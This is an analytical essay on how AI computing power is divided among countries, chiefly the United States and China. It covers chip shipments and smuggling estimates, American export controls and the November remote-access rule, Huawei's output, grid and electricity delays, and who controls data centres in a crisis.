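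Companies' share of the total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to between 15 and 20%. The performance of the best public machines grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for the best company machines. The most expensive American government machines cost less than a tenth as much as Colossus, and a government usually builds only a few.

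By March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the data and China had 15%. Britain, Germany and Japan, once strong in public supercomputing, had very little. Pilz and colleagues explain this by the move from public to private ownership. When companies took over, the machines went to the country that already had the big cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 68% of the world cloud market in 2019.

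The size of the American lead depends on the arithmetic precision used to measure it. At 16 bits, the American machines totalled 910 exaflop/s and the Chinese machines 190, a ratio of 4.8. In H100-equivalents, which take fast 8-bit arithmetic into account, the totals were 850,000 and 110,000, a ratio of 7.7. Many of the Chinese machines probably use chips that run no faster at lower precision. The European Union had 50,000 H100-equivalents.

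The larger problem is that the search found only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It found about half of Meta's capacity, none of Apple's and few of Google's TPUs, so it may well understate the American share. Leaving out a single machine, Colossus, would also lower the American share to about 70%. In the data, China's share rose to about 40% in early 2022 and then fell, but Pilz and colleagues can't tell whether that happened or whether they missed some machines.

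### Following the chips

A newer method tracks chips through customs records, so it doesn't depend on owners announcing their machines. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* (2026) gives Epoch AI's yearly figures for the American share, which was 60 to 63% from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were weaker.

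Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, or about 3% of the world total. The estimate is very uncertain, and at its upper end most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled. At the central estimate, smuggled chips would raise Chinese companies' share of the world total from just over 5% to about 8%.

China publishes a figure of its own. An official at the industry ministry said that the country's "intelligent computing" capacity had reached 2,592 exaflop/s by the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to the state newspaper Global Times (2026). That is over a thousand times the score with which China's LineShine leads the TOP500, but the TOP500 uses 64-bit numbers. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, labels the ministry's figure for June, 2,185 exaflop/s, as 16-bit. The September figure continues the same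 series, so it is very probably 16-bit too:

2,592 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.6 million H100s

China's official figure for its AI computing capacity fits the independent evidence fairly well, though official figures of this sort invite suspicion. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives 1,590 exaflop/s for the end of 2025, equal to about 1.6 million H100s. Epoch AI's estimates for the same date are about 1 million for Chinese companies plus the 660,000 smuggled. The match is this close partly by luck, because Epoch AI counts only the leading chips and uses 8-bit speeds.

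Chip sales provide another check on the official total, which rose by 595 exaflop/s in the first half of 2026. The research firm IDC counted 2.008 million AI chips shipped in China in those months, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Dividing the increase by the number of chips gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, a third of an H100, which is plausible if many were cheap inference chips.

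China's capacity grew by 146%, or 2.46-fold, while the world's grew about 2.6-fold by Epoch AI's estimate, so China roughly kept its share rather than catching up. If the world had 16 to 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and that total grew at the same rate, it reached 33 to 41 million by September, and China's 2.6 million were 6 to 8% of it.

China's capacity is also more scattered. CGTN Japanese's *中国のAI向け計算能力が2185EFLOPSに到達 人型ロボットは世界の過半数に* (2026) reports 52 sites with more than 10,000 GPUs. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The ministry says the overall utilisation rate of China's computing facilities is 71.4%. However, ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* reports that some data centres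 built under a programme to move computing to the country's west stand idle and that their capacity is hard to sell.

The ministry wants 9,800 exaflop/s by 2030, with clusters of up to 100,000 chips, according to Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026). Reaching that target would take growth of only about 37% a year, and the target is half of what Pilz and colleagues project for the world's largest single machine that year. It may be cautious, though, because the official figure had by September passed the 2,576.5 exaflop/s that IDC and the server maker Inspur forecast for 2026, as reported in Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* (2026).

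### What the extra capacity buys

With more chips, American laboratories can train larger models and try more ideas. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company machines were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, which left plenty of capacity for experiments. The gap in spending suggests that the American advantage will continue. According to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), Goldman Sachs expected the five American hyperscalers to invest about $764 billion in 2026, and China's four largest internet companies about $102 billion.

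The lead this gives in ability is a matter of months. Heffernan reports an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, which puts the American advantage in training compute at about 16-fold. By itself this would mean a lead of about 13 months. The calculation used earlier for smaller laboratories, with compute growing 4.5-fold a year and methods improving threefold, gives the same answer:

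ln(16) ÷ ln(13.5) ≈ 1.07 years

The institute thinks the real American lead is only about six and a half months, because Chinese laboratories close half of the gap by training on American models' answers. If so, much of the Chinese laboratories' progress depends on models that American companies paid to build.

Chinese models, the usual evidence that hardware matters less than people think, may be further behind American ones than rankings based on users' preferences show. In March 2026 the best Chinese model trailed the best American model by only 2.7% in one such ranking, according to Heffernan. But when the American and British governments tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, they found it well behind the newest American models in hacking ability.

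The laboratories may also have used better hardware than China officially has. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reports a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow into China. The chips could have been in data centres abroad. If the study is right, these models are weaker evidence that good ideas can replace good chips.

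A lead of half a year may still matter a great deal in some fields. A country whose model is the first to find a new kind of software flaw can repair its own systems before others can attack them.

The American advantage in how many copies of a model can be run is larger, and it is harder to erase because a Chinese laboratory that copies an American model's abilities still needs chips to run its own version. In the earlier example, a million AI agents needed about 33,000 H100s for their arithmetic. With 72% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the United States could have run over 430 million such agents. China could have run about 48 million with its official total.

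Nobody would use every chip this way. Much of the benefit also goes to whoever rents the capacity. If a German carmaker runs its AI agents in Virginia, the cloud company earns the profit and the American government collects some tax, but the carmaker gets the work the agents do.

### Deciding who may have the chips

The American government can also decide who gets to use advanced chips. It has restricted their export to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it loosened the rules and began to consider, case by case, applications to export Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including a 25% tariff, testing in the United States, and a limit on sales to China of half the number sold to American customers.

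The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated in March that up to a million chips could reach China this way, with about four times the computing power of all the chips China could make that year. By 11 May the government had approved 879,868 chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026).

Few of the licensed chips reached China, mainly because Beijing restricted imports to make its companies buy Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, or about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, and gave no reason.

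Chinese companies also rented chips in other countries. Singh (2026), in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that this rented capacity could be a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026. If the official 2.6 million H100s are all in China, renting abroad would add nearly 900,000 more.

On 16 November the American government moved to close this route. Under the new rule, sellers need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from China and some other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 2,000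 trillion 8-bit operations per second and scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s.

This limit is low, but 750 H100s at 40% utilisation could still repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in about 127 days. The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones, so a company might also rent from many separate sites. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the chips are for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

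Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China". China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures without naming any, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). On 20 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he saw no need for further limits on older chips.

Most of this power comes from American chip design rather than from the hyperscalers' data centres. The rule applies to a Malaysian company's building because the chips in it are Nvidia's. The controls are easier to enforce because there are only a few hyperscalers, but the United States would have much the same power even if its cloud companies were half the size.

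### Taiwan and Huawei

American companies still depend on TSMC's factories in Taiwan. A war or blockade there would stop most of the growth in American capacity, but it wouldn't take away the chips already installed. It could even preserve the American lead for a while, since the institute's estimate implies that China could make the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s in 2026, less than 2% of what the United States already had at the end of 2025.

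How long such a lead would last depends on how much Chinese factories can produce. Exame cites a report that China wants to raise its wafer output from under 20,000 to 100,000 within two years and to 500,000 by 2030. If China's AI chip production grew in proportion, it would reach about 6 million H100-equivalents a year, and the United States could lose its lead within a few years if it had no supplies from Taiwan. China's plan is very ambitious because it can't buy the most advanced manufacturing equipment.

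Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, shipped 572,000 in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to The Standard. Nvidia's shipments there fell by 44% to 678,000. But these are counts of chips, and Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei's count is also hard to reconcile with the estimate of 250,000 H100-equivalents for the whole year. Both can be right only if the average Huawei chip has less than about a quarter of an H100's computing power, or if many of the chips contain parts that Huawei already had in stock.

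For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in a single recent quarter. Export controls give Huawei a protected market, so they may speed up its progress in the long run. For now, its output is too small to replace the chips China can't buy.

### Electricity and the speed of connection

China, however, leads in electricity. It generated a third as much as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They write that China has more than enough power and land for every chip it could plausibly produce. At 1,500 watts each, 2.6 million H100s would need about 4 gigawatts. Even if Chinese chips used three times as much power for the same work, they would need 12 gigawatts, about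 1% of China's average output.

American companies can get the chips but struggle to get the electricity to run them. In 2023, a new power source took five years on average to connect to the grid, compared with less than two years between 2000 and 2007. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive. The country built about 2,000 miles of new transmission lines a year from 2012 to 2016, but 700 a year from 2017 to 2021.

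Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to see how much such delays matter. It follows an imaginary 100-megawatt AI data centre over twelve years in ten countries. In the United States the project is worth about $10 billion over its life, and the model shows what various changes would cost:

| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One year's delay | $550 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
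| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three months' delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| A hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

Electricity matters less than one might expect because it takes up less than 5% of revenue in the model. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the investment and cost much the same everywhere. The data centre earns nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity. A delay postpones this income without destroying it, and the owner can usually buy the chips later too. The loss is about what an investor would suffer from receiving the whole $10 billion a year late at an interest rate of 6%:

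$10 billion − $10 billion ÷ 1.06 ≈ $570 million

If the chips have already arrived and lie idle, the loss is greater, because they go out of date.

The order of the table is weak evidence by itself, because a year's delay and a doubling of prices are arbitrary amounts to compare. The actual differences between countries are more convincing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project takes 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The extra 18 months in Germany, compared with the United States, would cost roughly $800 million, nearly twice as much as doubling the price of power.

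The American position is fragile by this measure. The United States ranks second in the model, behind the Emirates, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well. American builders are fast partly because many states let them generate power on site with gas turbines, which can save a year or more. But turbines are also in short supply, and the manufacturer GE Vernova has sold its output through 2028.

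The model leaves out China, so it can't show whether faster power connections there would close the gap with the United States. They probably wouldn't close much of it, since a data centre that gets power quickly is of little use without chips. The model's results are more useful for predicting where American companies will build next. If they can't get power at home, they will put more of their chips abroad.

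### Where the chips are, who owns them and who can use them

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu of the University of Oxford, distinguishes three things people may mean when they say a country has AI computing power: the data centres are on its territory, its companies own them, or its companies designed the chips. Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta*, citing the Oxford work, reports that only 33 countries host cloud data centres with AI chips, and only 24 have the kind suited to training. American companies designed over 95% of the chips, and only the United States and China have any from domestic makers.

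A country may have many chips within its borders even if its government can use very few of them.

Europe has little computing capacity of its own by any of these standards. The European Union hosts less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI computing, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. The European Commission wants to support large public-private sites called AI gigafactories, and received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but a year later it had still not formally asked for proposals. The Abilene site received its first chips that same June and was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December 2025.

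European governments could instead attract American companies' data centres, which they could tax, inspect and regulate. They still wouldn't control the models that run there, and a model on a local machine falls behind unless its foreign developer keeps updating it.

The Emirates have gone furthest in this direction. Their officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first, which is why building there is so fast. But they depend on American chips, and Pilz and colleagues point out that the United States could withhold these if a foreign project threatened its lead. The location is also a risk for the American owners, since Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's Stargate site there. In the model, a long war would drop the Emirates from first place to sixth.

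Host countries have some power because they can switch a data centre off. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this with the power of oil exporters, and think that a host with even a few per cent of world capacity could do real harm. So although American companies' sites in the Gulf count as American capacity in a table of owners, the American government can't rely on them in a crisis as it could on sites in Texas.

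China's government has more influence over its companies than most governments do, but it can't direct all their chips either. At the end of 2025, a national platform could assign work to 110 exaflop/s of computing power, about 7% of the official total. A change in American rules can also cut Chinese companies off from the capacity they rent abroad, as the November rule may do.

The American government directly controls only a small part of the computing capacity on its territory. Its laboratories own machines such as El Capitan, and in October 2025 the Department of Energy announced Solstice, which it is building with Nvidia and Oracle. Solstice will have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or less than 2% of the country's capacity at the end of 2025.

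Universities have much less computing capacity than these companies. They can rent chips, but 5,000 H100s at $2 per chip per hour cost $7.2 million a month, more than most research grants. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme the National Science Foundation started in 2024, gives researchers time on government machines and on chips that companies contribute. It helps many small projects but provides far less computing than a leading laboratory uses. As a result, fewer people outside the companies can study the most capable models or check what the companies claim about them.

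In an emergency the government could go further by using the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to put national defence contracts ahead of other customers. A large data centre can switch to a new job much faster than a car factory can switch to making tanks. The government would still need the companies' engineers and probably their models, and the companies could challenge an order in court. This makes private capacity in the United States a kind of reserve. It is more useful to the government than the same chips abroad, but less useful than machines the government already runs.

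Officials would need to know what is in that reserve to use it. Pilz and colleagues warn that governments increasingly lack data on the AI capacity in their own countries, because companies now own most of it and have little reason to publish details. They suggest requiring companies to report the performance of their largest machines and the total extent of their infrastructure.
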